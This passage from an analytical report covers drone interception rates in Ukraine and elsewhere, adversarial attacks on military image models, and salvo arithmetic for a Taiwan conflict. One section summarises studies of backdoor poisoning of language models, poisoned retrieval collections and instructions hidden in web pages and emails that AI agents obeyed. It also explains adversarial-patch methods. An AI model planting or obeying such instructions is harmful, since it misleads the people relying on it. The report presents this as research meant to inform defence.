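All these rates come from the defenders, and Ukraine has reasons to look both competent and in need of help. But its numbers are far more useful than Russia's. Russia reported destroying 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November but doesn't publish the number launched, so nobody can calculate a rate. Owl Insight also notes that pictures of targets hit by Ukrainian drones keep appearing on social media. Independent tallies contain errors too. For example, Owl Insight's list for November has 194 Russian missiles shot down out of "at least 159" launched.

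The word "stopped" also covers different outcomes. The General Staff's total for the week in November includes drones that its forces "shot down or suppressed". A suppressed drone may have crashed in a suburb, or failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

Decoys distort the interception rate further. For October, the armed forces reported 4,859 Shaheds destroyed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet drones and 4,455 other drones, a total of 7,143. The ministry's total is nearly 2,300 higher because it includes Gerbera and Parodiya decoys. The rate counts a stopped decoy the same as a stopped armed drone. If, to use invented numbers, Russia sent 600 armed drones and 400 decoys, and Ukraine stopped 85 percent of the armed drones while 95 percent of the decoys crashed or were brought down by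 gunfire, the reported rate would be 89 percent, four points higher than the rate for armed drones. Decoys could also lower the reported rate if crews learned to recognise and ignore them.

Changes in what people count can look like changes in performance. Welsch suspects that Russia has been sending older Geran-2s to the front line, where they are harder to stop and may be left out of data on attacks on cities. Owl Insight's November total covers night attacks, although Russia now also launches many drones by day. The same tally implies just under 6,000 drones for October, fewer than the armed forces' count of Shaheds alone.

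Daily records are the least reliable guide to interception rates. Ukraine stopped a record 84 percent of Russian jet Shaheds on 30 September, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), but it stopped 55 percent over the whole month. The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that Ukraine could stop 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. A week earlier, his General Staff had reported a rate of 91 percent for ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and decoys combined.

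Comparing the number of drones that got through with the number of objects hit gives a rough check on the air force's honesty. In June, by Welsch's count, 571 drones got through and 485 objects were hit. If the air force were hiding large numbers of drones that got through, the hits would probably exceed the number it admits to. However, some damage goes unreported, especially at military sites.

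### The Red Sea and the war with Iran

The United States faced large numbers of cheap drones in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in November 2023. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, then head of the US Navy's surface forces, said that Navy ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 160 shells from their main guns and 20 other missiles in about 15 months. At roughly $2 million for each SM-2 and $4 million for each SM-6, those two types alone cost about $560 million.

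No Houthi weapon hit an American warship in that time, but by July 2025 the Houthis had sunk four merchant ships using missiles, explosive boats and boarding parties. Many shipping companies were still sending their vessels around Africa, because the few attacks that got through were enough to deter insurers and captains.

A single drone that gets through defenses can also be deadly on land. In January 2024, one launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan.

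The larger test came when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran attacked American forces and the Gulf states with missiles and drones. The Kyiv Independent reports that Iranian drones got past sophisticated American defences and caused billions of dollars in damage, and that Ukrainian interceptors and specialists came to help defend American bases. This is a summary in a Ukrainian newspaper's article about Ukraine's skill at drone defence, and damage can't be converted into an interception rate without a count of launches. But the account fits what American commanders said about their own trials at home, where finding drones went much better than stopping them. It also explains why the Pentagon has bought so many cheap interceptors since.

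The war used up more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors, worth over $4 billion at the price above. American factories were delivering around 600 of the newest type a year, so replacing them would take well over a year. Patriot's main task is stopping ballistic missiles, so drones don't account for the whole total. But each interceptor fired at a drone leaves one fewer for ballistic missiles, which little else can stop.

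Ukraine stopped 37 percent of ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026 but only 17 percent in April, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) considered likely to reflect shortages of Patriot and other interceptors after the Iran war. The rate recovered to 41 percent in June, then fell from 44 percent on 15 June to 17 percent on 2 July and zero on 6 July. Another reason for poor results, according to Welsch, is that Russia has made its missiles dive more steeply at the end of their flight, but a fall to zero within three weeks looks more like a shortage of interceptors.

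Using scarce Patriots against both drones and missiles in one theatre indirectly contributed to a shortage in another. Ukrainian military intelligence believes that Russia reorganised its production in the spring to make more ballistic and cruise missiles because Ukraine was short of Patriots. In July Russia launched 376 of these missiles, the most in any month of the war. By then drones caused about 28 percent of the total destruction, down from around 40 percent in 2025.

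### How much of this is a contest with AI

The record so far has very little evidence of how well defences work against AI. Most Shaheds follow a preset course, and those with a camera and modem have a human pilot some of the time. The defenders are mostly stopping cheap aircraft in large numbers.

The Geran-4 is a partial exception. Welsch reports that it has a wide-angle camera for choosing targets and autonomous terminal guidance, which does the same job as the pixel lock on smaller drones. But the published rates separate drones by engine, not guidance, so they do not show how much AI adds to the gap between 77 and 91 percent. Speed is enough to explain most of that gap, since a Geran-4 without AI would still cross the defended zone in under two and a half minutes.

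AI could matter more on the front line, where drones look for vehicles and trenches. Ukraine's General Staff reported that its troops stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones in the week from 29 October to 4 November, according to the German defence site hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) ("Shoot-down rate of loitering munitions"). That is 91 percent, but more than 700 still got through. Some Molniyas reportedly choose their own targets, but again there is no separate shoot-down rate for them.

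People still do nearly all of the work of shooting down drones and missiles in Ukraine, but software helps some interceptors home in on their targets, and Ihnat says that automated systems have begun to appear among the mobile gun teams. The defence ministry credits automated turrets run by private air-defence groups with over 60 targets, while Ukraine counted more than 8,000 long-range drones and missiles destroyed in October alone.

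RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) describes Russian strikes that open with waves of many hundreds of drones, and Breaking Defense's (2026) account of the study adds that Russia sends decoys among them to saturate the defences. These decoys may be the closest thing to an AI problem in Ukraine's record, because telling a Parodiya decoy from a Shahed is a problem of perception.

### Whether the defence is keeping pace

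Ukraine's defences work against ordinary Shaheds and, after a very bad late summer, now stop about 80 percent of jet-powered drones. The share that still gets through is large, and Drapatyi called it "a bloody awful situation for us", according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The United Nations counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than a year earlier, although missiles and glide bombs caused many of those deaths.

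Cost is no longer the problem with propeller drones, but it could become one again with jet drones, because cheap interceptors struggle to reach them and Ukraine is using expensive weapons instead. F-16 fighters account for about 40 percent of jet drone kills. If that share held for the 2,062 jet drones that Ukraine downed on November nights, F-16s shot down over 800 of them that month. Pilots don't always need a missile for each one, and RUSI found that Ukraine has changed its fighter tactics and armed other aircraft to make interception cheaper. But Drapatyi acknowledged problems with the supply of air-to-air missiles for both the F-16s and the older MiGs, which more money can't fix quickly if the factories are already busy.

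Adapting has taken longest, even though Ukraine had most of a year's notice after the Geran-4 first appeared in summer 2025. Harasym and colleagues blame the country's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the switch to jets. But the interceptor engineer who spoke to the Kyiv Independent said that the jets' slow arrival had given his team time to build faster prototypes. Both can be right, because faster prototypes make little difference until someone orders a few thousand of them.

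At the end of August, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* quoted the new defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, on the need to increase production to thousands of units. By then Russia had also started launching drones steadily through the day, particularly at Kyiv, instead of only in massed night attacks. This keeps air-raid alerts going for hours and forces the government to work out how to keep buses running and shops open during them. Basmat reported that Zelenskyy had promised a response that autumn that would raise the interception rate "to well above 90%". By early December the rate for jet-powered drones was about 80 percent, up from 55 in September. Ukraine had recovered more than half of the lost ground but missed its target.

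The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 21, 2026* (2026) expects that a working jet interceptor would be cheap enough to reduce the need for missiles and would "reset the technological offense-defense race". Ukraine's first jet interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on August 21 and can return for another flight if it finds no target. The jet interceptors Ukraine was testing in August had a top speed of about 600 kilometres an hour, the same as the Geran-5.

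## Experiments in deceiving machine perception

A defender could make an attacking drone's software misread what its camera sees instead of shooting the drone down. Researchers have known since 2014 that they can mislead image-recognition models. In simulations, their best attacks hide a car from a detector in any weather, but printed decals had no detectable effect in one recent outdoor trial. Wooden dummies have worked better in Ukraine.

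### Why small changes add up

An image model receives a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results over many layers and produces a score for each type of object. Engineers train the model by computing a loss, which is large when the answer is wrong, and working out which way to adjust each weight to reduce it. An attacker can use the same calculation to find which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

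The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015):

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original picture and x' is the altered one. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how J responds to a change in each pixel. The sign function keeps only whether that response is positive or negative, and ε is the size of the change to each pixel.

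Suppose a very simple model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and classifies an image as a tank whenever the weighted sum, or score, is above zero. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but the 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and is no longer classified as a tank. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is two or three of the 256 steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person would hardly notice.

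Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, roughly thirty times smaller than if every change were chosen to push in the same direction. This is why a model can work despite dust and sensor noise but fail when someone chooses the changes.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. The bigger obstacle for an army is that the formula uses the gradient, and computing it exactly requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. In gray-box tests the attacker knows only the family the model belongs to, and in black-box tests the attacker has to build the attack on a different kind of model and hope that it also works on the target.

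### From pixels to paint

An army can rarely edit the images an enemy drone processes, so it has to change the scene in front of the camera. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers only part of a vehicle but can be as conspicuous as the designer likes. To make the patch work from more than one position, designers test each version in many simulated views, with different angles and lighting, and keep the changes that help on average.

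A printed adversarial decal loses much of its digital design. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, list three limits: a printer cannot reproduce every colour, a vehicle has limited flat roof space, and a camera high above blurs fine detail. In their set-up, each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre-wide decal designed at 256 pixels across appears only about 36 pixels wide, and the camera averages away any finer detail.

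The researchers compared each decal with an ordinary object of the same size, which few earlier studies had done. In simulation, none of the four object detectors they tried did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the adversarial decal than with the comparison object. Models that label every pixel of an image were easier to fool. The researchers detected no effect in a trial with printed decals, but the trial was small and could rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent. The simulated rate was 12.1 percent, so the printed decals may have matched the low success rate found in simulation.

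*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports much larger effects. Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, an old but widely used detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars, and they had full access to its weights. In digital images, a patch on the car's roof cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 56 to 6 percent. A random pattern on the roof cut it to 20 percent, so most of the drop came from putting any strange object on the car.

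In a 2022 experiment cited by Woo and Lee, Du and colleagues tested printed patches by filming cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. With a patch on the roof, the detector's confidence that a car was present fell to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level on a side street, and to between 21 and 75 percent in a car park. Strips laid on the ground around the car had reduced confidence the most in digital tests, but they worked less well than roof patches on the street, probably because small errors in placement or viewpoint spoil the pattern. Lower confidence does not always mean a miss, since a detector that starts with very high confidence can lose a quarter of it and still report the car.

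### Moving cameras

An attack drone's movement weakens the effect of adversarial textures on its detector more than bad weather does. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that paints these textures onto three-dimensional objects and films them along different camera paths. In a sample of 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method, the detector missed the object in 14 even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86.

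The success rate was 78 percent for a fixed camera looking down and 20 percent for a camera flying past. Weather made no significant difference, but the researchers had designed each texture for the weather in which they tested it, an advantage no army would have. The type of object mattered most. The attack hid buses in 8 of 10 cases, cars in 4 of 8 and pedestrians in 1 of 10, probably because detectors recognise people by their outline, which paint does not change.

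The same team then tested fixed patterns on one car against a single detector. A score of 1 means the detector found the car as reliably as possible, and 0 means it never did.

| Pattern on the car | Fixed camera, clear noon | Fixed camera, night | Camera flying past, clear noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
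| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ALLUDE's own | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

ALLUDE's pattern worked perfectly in front of a fixed camera in all nine kinds of weather. When the camera flew past, ALLUDE's pattern and two of the three published designs did worse than random paint. The third, RAUCA, did only slightly better. At night, random paint hid the car as well as any of the adversarial designs.

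This result comes from one simulated car and one detector, and the other three patterns had been designed against different models. Still, Shrestha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about detectors by a different method. Together, the results suggest that a good part of the adversarial success reported in papers comes from making a vehicle look odd. An army that paints its trucks in strange colours may get much of the benefit without knowing anything about the enemy's model.

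### Unknown models and more than one sensor

Studies conflict on how well attacks work against AI models that were not used to design them. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that vehicle camouflage cut the detection accuracy of such models by at least 47.1 percent, although the only physical test projected the patterns onto scale-model vehicles. *VFACamou* (2026), which covers patterned clothing, also reports good results against such models, in digital tests. But *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) found that attacks were much less effective against unknown models that were less similar to those used to design them.

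These findings are compatible if most of the "unknown" models in the successful tests were close relatives of the known ones. Academic detectors often share designs and public training images. A military model trained on secret pictures of armoured vehicles could differ much more, and its owner will not let an enemy test patterns on it. An attacker could build a substitute model instead. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how researchers made the first vehicle camouflage of this kind by training a second network to imitate the detector's responses, then searching for a pattern that fooled the second network. This requires a great many responses from the original detector. Captured drones are a more promising source of information, since the analysts who took apart crashed Russian V2Us had the hardware that runs the model.

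Additional sensors make the attacker's job harder, since printed patches that confuse a camera have little effect on radar. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied cameras that protect a port from explosive uncrewed boats. Patches on the hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29 percent of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the model. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever radar detects a boat that the camera misses would catch these boats. To avoid the alarm, the patches would have to make the camera label a hostile boat as benign, which none of the 420 patch configurations did.

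A physical disguise can deceive machine perception without access to the model. Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks, and some of their boats carried dummies that made them look crewed. Such a boat appears on camera as a fishing boat and on radar as a boat, so no alarm sounds. The disguise would also fool a human lookout.

### Poisoned data and misled language models

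An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data to corrupt it before anyone uses it. The strongest public measurements concern language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which gets harder as models grow.

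Making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it misjudge an invasion fleet, and gibberish is easy to notice. But the experiment shows that the volume of training data alone offers little protection.

Militaries are more likely to use an already trained model that searches a collection of reports and answers questions from what it finds. In *PoisonedRAG*, Wei Zou and colleagues (2024) found that adding five misleading texts per question to a collection of millions made the model give the attacker's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. Intelligence services collect material in which an enemy can plant such texts, including intercepted messages, news sites and social media. The attacker has to guess the questions, but a question about where a particular brigade is located is easier to guess than most.

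Planted text can also contain instructions. In *InjecAgent*, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues (2024) hid commands in the web pages and emails that AI agents read during a task, and an agent based on GPT-4 followed them in 24 percent of cases. This matters for planning software, which might one day order supplies or move units as well as write summaries. Both tests used models that are now more than two years old, and newer ones are probably harder to mislead. Neither test used a military system, where analysts may compare several sources before anyone acts.

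Image models are open to a slower kind of poisoning, in which an army puts false objects where it knows that enemy drones are collecting pictures. Bastian's (2025) slides on DARPA's SABER programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, list this first among eight weak points in a battlefield AI system. The attack works only if the enemy trains on the bad data. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective contractor asked for a guarantee that the defending team would do so in SABER's field tests, and DARPA replied that there were "no guarantees necessarily". An army would have no such guarantee in a war.

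### What the defences cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this with a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their ordinary model was right on 95.2 percent of clean pictures and 3.5 percent of attacked ones. The hardened model was right on 87.3 percent of clean pictures and 45.8 percent of attacked ones, so it resisted attacks better but made more than twice as many mistakes on clean pictures. Later work with larger models and more data has reduced this loss of accuracy. An army that expects few adversarial patterns and many ordinary trucks may still be worse off with a hardened model. Training against tiny pixel changes also does not help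 a model tell an inflatable tank from a real one, because the picture of the decoy has not been altered.

Combining sensors can expose disguised boats, but it also produces false alarms. Reifschneider compared the type of boat the camera reported with the way the boat moved, since it is unusual for a recreational boat to head straight for a port at speed. A rule based on how fast the boat closed in on the port caught 94 to 95 percent of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats posing as recreational craft, while a rule based on speed alone caught 12 percent. Using both rules raised a false alarm on 4.9 percent of harmless boats overall and 12.3 percent of recreational ones. If 200 recreational boats approached on a summer day, that would mean about 25 false alarms.

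The attacker can avoid both rules by going slowly. From six nautical miles out, staying under the limit takes at least 31 minutes, while a boat at 40 knots would need nine. But a boat that appears to be sailing past and turns at the last moment might give the defender only about a minute's warning. These results come from simulated attacks that used recorded ship-tracking data in place of radar.

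The standard advice for avoiding poisoned data is to check provenance, which means recording where each item came from, sealing it against later changes and training only on items with a trustworthy history. This needn't reduce accuracy directly, but it shrinks the pool of data, and an army would have to discard much of what it most wants, such as captured footage and pictures from social media. Provenance checks also miss poisoning that takes place in front of the camera, because a photograph of a dummy gun taken by an army's own drone has a trustworthy history.

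### GARD and SABER

DARPA has paid for research on these problems since 2019, when it announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). GARD funded universities and companies to develop general defences and tools for testing them, and the tools went to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office in 2024. Most of this work took place in laboratories.

Its successor in this field, SABER, tests the attacks in realistic surroundings because, according to DARPA, they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The red team may combine printed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack makes the AI fail. In the first set of exercises, it tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each event lasts at least a week, and the attackers'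 access to information about the target varies from full to almost none.

DARPA's measure of success is

R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the share of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that one attack stops the vehicle completely but uses 90 percent of the time and money allowed. It scores 1/0.6, or 1.7. Another only halves the vehicle's speed but uses 10 percent of each, and scores 4.3. By this measure a cheap trick that half works can easily beat an elaborate one that works perfectly, which seems right for a war.

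DARPA had published no results from the exercises by early December 2026. BAE Systems received its $3.9 million contract only in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million in May. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, described four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and then a similar period with drones. If preparation began in February 2026, the drone exercises would begin in about March 2027. Outsiders may not learn much even then, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

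SABER excludes language models, so it will provide little information about the intelligence and planning software described above. It also excludes work on improving the target's defences, although the attackers will share what they learn. When asked whether proposals could include ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". A Chinese planner who reads that answer has some reason to see SABER as a weapons programme as well as a safety check. The security dilemma applies here because a team that is good at breaking American drones will know a good deal about breaking Chinese ones.

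### Decoys in Ukraine

Ordinary deception has a record in combat that adversarial patterns lack. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, the American rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. The number came from Ukrainian officials, who had reason to exaggerate, but even half as many missiles would have cost Russia far more than the decoys cost Ukraine.

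Deception can use sound as well as visual cues. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukrainian drones first dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Dozens of armed ground robots then made the real attack from somewhere else and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line.

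Neither case is much evidence about AI, because as far as anyone knows only people were fooled. But the same dummy would probably mislead an image-recognition model, which has learned what a rocket launcher looks like from pictures of rocket launchers. CSIS found that decoys already cause problems for automatic target recognition in Ukraine, and the PLA claimed the same effect at Zhurihe. Decoys that work on human pilots now should also work on autonomous drones in the future, while adversarial patterns are useless against humans.

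American doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, normally aims deception at the enemy commander's decisions and uses the enemy's sensors to feed the commander a false story. Deception can add to the commander's doubts or make the commander confident of something false. A patch that hides a vehicle can at best add doubt, while a wooden launcher creates false confidence and also makes the enemy waste a missile. When a drone chooses its own target, there is no commander to persuade, so deception only has to fool the machine, which strengthens the case for adversarial patterns.

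### Which method is stronger

On present evidence, traditional deception works better than adversarial patterns. It requires no knowledge of the enemy's model and can fool several sensors at once, for instance with a heater inside an inflatable tank. It has also led enemies to waste missiles, whereas the evidence for adversarial patterns comes mostly from simulators. The two methods overlap more than the literature suggests, since random paint did about as well as expert designs when the camera moved.

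Decoys also have weaknesses. They take work to build, transport and move convincingly, and a drone hovering close enough can often reveal that the wheels are painted on. Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models, so a popular type of decoy should gradually lose its effect on them. The PLA is trying to buy models that combine ordinary cameras with infrared, and these will make the cheapest decoys obsolete first.

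The best argument for adversarial attacks is scale. A wooden launcher fools one drone crew at a time, but thousands of drones may carry identical copies of one model. An army that captured a copy and found a pattern that reliably fooled it could, in principle, hide from all of them at once. That would be a devastating surprise on the first day of a war, which is reason enough to take SABER's exercises seriously.

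A pattern that deceives a drone's vision model might not work for long. Drone software in Ukraine already needs updating every few weeks, and each new version of the model could make the pattern ineffective. The defender would have to repaint every truck each time this happened, and the attacker can send out a new model overnight.

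## War games and calculations of a conflict over Taiwan

The United States and China have never fought each other with drones, so forecasts of how well their defences would work in a war over Taiwan come from war games and models. The best-known American plan is to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned machines. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. The aim, according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), was to make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" to gain time for everything else.

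The plan works only if China's defences cannot cope with the drones. American bases would face the same problem in reverse.

### The arithmetic of saturation

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer and tactician, devised the salvo model for ships that fire missiles at one another. In the model's simplest form, the number of attackers that get through is the total minus the number that the defence can stop at once. A defence that can stop 60 drones lets 40 through from an attack of 100 and 140 from an attack of 200, so doubling the attack multiplies the number that get through by 3.5.

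The full model also covers the damage. If A ships each fire α accurate missiles at B ships, and each of the B ships can stop z missiles and takes x hits to put out of action, the number of ships lost is

ΔB = (αA − zB) / x

Suppose ten ships each fire ten missiles at twelve enemy ships. Each enemy ship can stop five missiles and takes four hits to disable. Then 100 − 60 = 40 missiles get through and disable ten of the twelve ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) calls the number of hits needed to disable a ship its "staying power". Concrete shelters and spare fuel tanks can raise an airbase's staying power.

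The table shows what happens to the simple example when one thing changes at a time.

| Case | Leakers, 100 armed drones | Leakers, 200 armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Defence stops 60 | 40 | 140 |
| Defence stops 90 | 10 | 110 |
| Defence stops 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Attacker adds one decoy per armed drone | 70 | 170 |
| Jamming removes half the drones first | 0 | 40 |
| Jamming removes a tenth first | 30 | 120 |

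The decoy row assumes that crews cannot tell decoys from armed drones, so half of their 60 interceptions are wasted.

The factor of 3.5 depends on the numbers chosen. If the defence can stop 90 drones, leakers fall by 30 in both attacks, but the factor rises to 11. In every row, once the defence is stopping as many drones as it can, each additional drone that reaches it gets through.

Jamming is valuable because it stops more drones as the attack gets larger. In the example, it removes 50 drones from the smaller attack and 100 from the larger one, while guns and interceptors remove 60 at most. Self-guided drones would therefore do the most harm to a defence that relies on jamming. If jamming stops only a tenth of them, the defence does almost as badly as it would with no jammers.

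Real defences rarely have such a sharp limit. Kyiv's defences evidently had capacity to spare during Russia's largest raids of early summer 2026. Russia tries to use up that capacity by mixing weapons. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* describes attacks that combine drones with cruise and ballistic missiles, so that commanders have to divide their interceptors among them.

A defence can also run out of interceptors over a long attack. Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, model a defender who fires, checks the result and fires again if necessary, and who also uses "soft" measures such as jamming. If the defender has 100 interceptors, each with a 68 percent chance of a kill, and fires up to two at each drone, about five drones in an attack of 50 get through. In an attack of 200, about 132 get through, because the interceptors run out after about 76 drones.

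If jamming disables half of the 200 drones and the crews can see which ones, about 32 of the remaining 100 get through. If the crews cannot tell, they waste half their interceptors on drones that are already harmless, and about 66 get through. Counter-AI attacks could cause the same problem, since a drone with confused vision software may keep flying and look as dangerous as before.

### Chinese drones against American bases

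The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has published three studies of drones and Taiwan. Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell worked on all three, so the studies' shared conclusions are not independent findings.

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) drew on recent wars and a tabletop exercise meant to produce new ideas for using drones. It concluded that China was in a better position than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in an invasion because its fleet was large, varied and fairly cheap. Distance also put the Americans at a disadvantage.

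Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, then tested how American forces might defend themselves. Three teams played US military planners, who positioned their forces and drew up air defence plans, while the organisers scripted China's attacks in advance. The exercise began on day 42 of a war, when both sides had used up their best long-range missiles and interceptors. The Americans had small numbers of lasers, microwave weapons, jammers, interceptor drones and improved cannon shells.

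Half of the exercise took place on Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 29 square kilometres close to Taiwan, where the players had to protect US Marines. China first sent 18 propeller drones in three waves, and then a drone boat that launched smaller drones. The teams had ample defences against both. The third attack was a swarm of about 220 small drones. The swarm was autonomous and could reorganise itself after losses.

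The other half dealt with American fighters spread over airbases on Mindanao in the Philippines. Jet-powered drones attacked them, first 20 in four waves, then 35 together with four cruise missiles and a ballistic missile, and finally 30 autonomous drones launched at once to destroy F-35 fighters. The bases were about 160 kilometres apart, and the teams did not have enough defences to cover them.

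In the salvo model, dispersing aircraft weakens the defence of each base. If a defence that can stop 60 drones is split evenly among five bases, each base can stop 12. An attacker who sends 100 drones at one base then gets 88 through, compared with 40 if the whole defence were there. Dispersal may still be worthwhile, because it protects the aircraft at the other four bases.

Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that some attacks would inevitably get through and that American defences "are not keeping pace". They expected most strikes to suppress American forces rather than destroy them, but forces could not attack the invasion fleet while sheltering. They recommended shelters and other passive protection, large stocks of cheap short-range interceptors and shells, and microwave weapons as a last layer of defence against swarms.

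The study does not give the number of weapons that got through the defenses in each attack. As a rough comparison, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones in late November 2026. At that rate, about eight of the 35 drones in the second Mindanao attack would get through. An isolated airbase might do worse, because Ukraine used fighters and gun crews spread across a large country.

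Some of the advice follows from the set-up, because an exercise that starts after both sides have exhausted their best interceptors is likely to recommend bigger stockpiles. The assumption that they would run out is plausible, though, since American soldiers in the Middle East scrambled to replace Coyote interceptors even when nobody was attacking their supply lines.

### Filling the strait with drones

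In the hellscape plan, China has to defend its ships against saturation attacks by drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, argue that the plan suits Taiwan better than the United States. Unless American troops were already on the island, their drones would have to fly much further, so each would cost more and there would be fewer of them.

Their version begins 80 kilometres from Taiwan's coast, where long-range drones, drone boats and underwater drones would attack the fleet. Between 40 and 5 kilometres, mines would slow the landing craft while medium-range drones attacked them. Over the last 5 kilometres and on the beaches, soldiers would use short-range drones with pixel lock.

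Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid with 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. They mainly help by drawing fire, since a ship carries a limited number of interceptors and its crew has little time to tell a cheap drone from a missile.

China's navy has more than 140 major surface combatants. Damaging 140 ships at ten per raid would take 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 Harpoons, even if no ship was hit twice. Taiwan would not need to damage them all, because the ships carrying troops would have to cross repeatedly. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, the Chinese navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip. If China lost a ship on the first day, it would also lose the several loads that ship would have carried later.

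Chinese countermeasures could lower these numbers. The fleet would jam navigation and communications, and militia boats would probably carry radar reflectors and false heat sources. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept this and let each weapon attack any ship it finds, so some of the ten ships might be militia boats of little value.

RAND's modelling assumed much better coordination. According to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive in Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, simulations that RAND ran partly with the US Air Force favoured large numbers of small autonomous drones that share data over a mesh network, in which each drone relays the others' messages. Such a network is harder to jam than a link to a distant pilot because the drones are close together. If Chinese jamming broke it, the swarm could no longer divide up its targets, and its results would probably fall towards the lower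 CNAS estimate.

These studies disagree about how drones would be used, but in both of them the attacker benefits from having more drones. CNAS therefore recommends that the United States buy more long-range drones and more defences against China's. A war game in which defences fail can be used to argue for building up both drones and defences.

### Games about attacks on software

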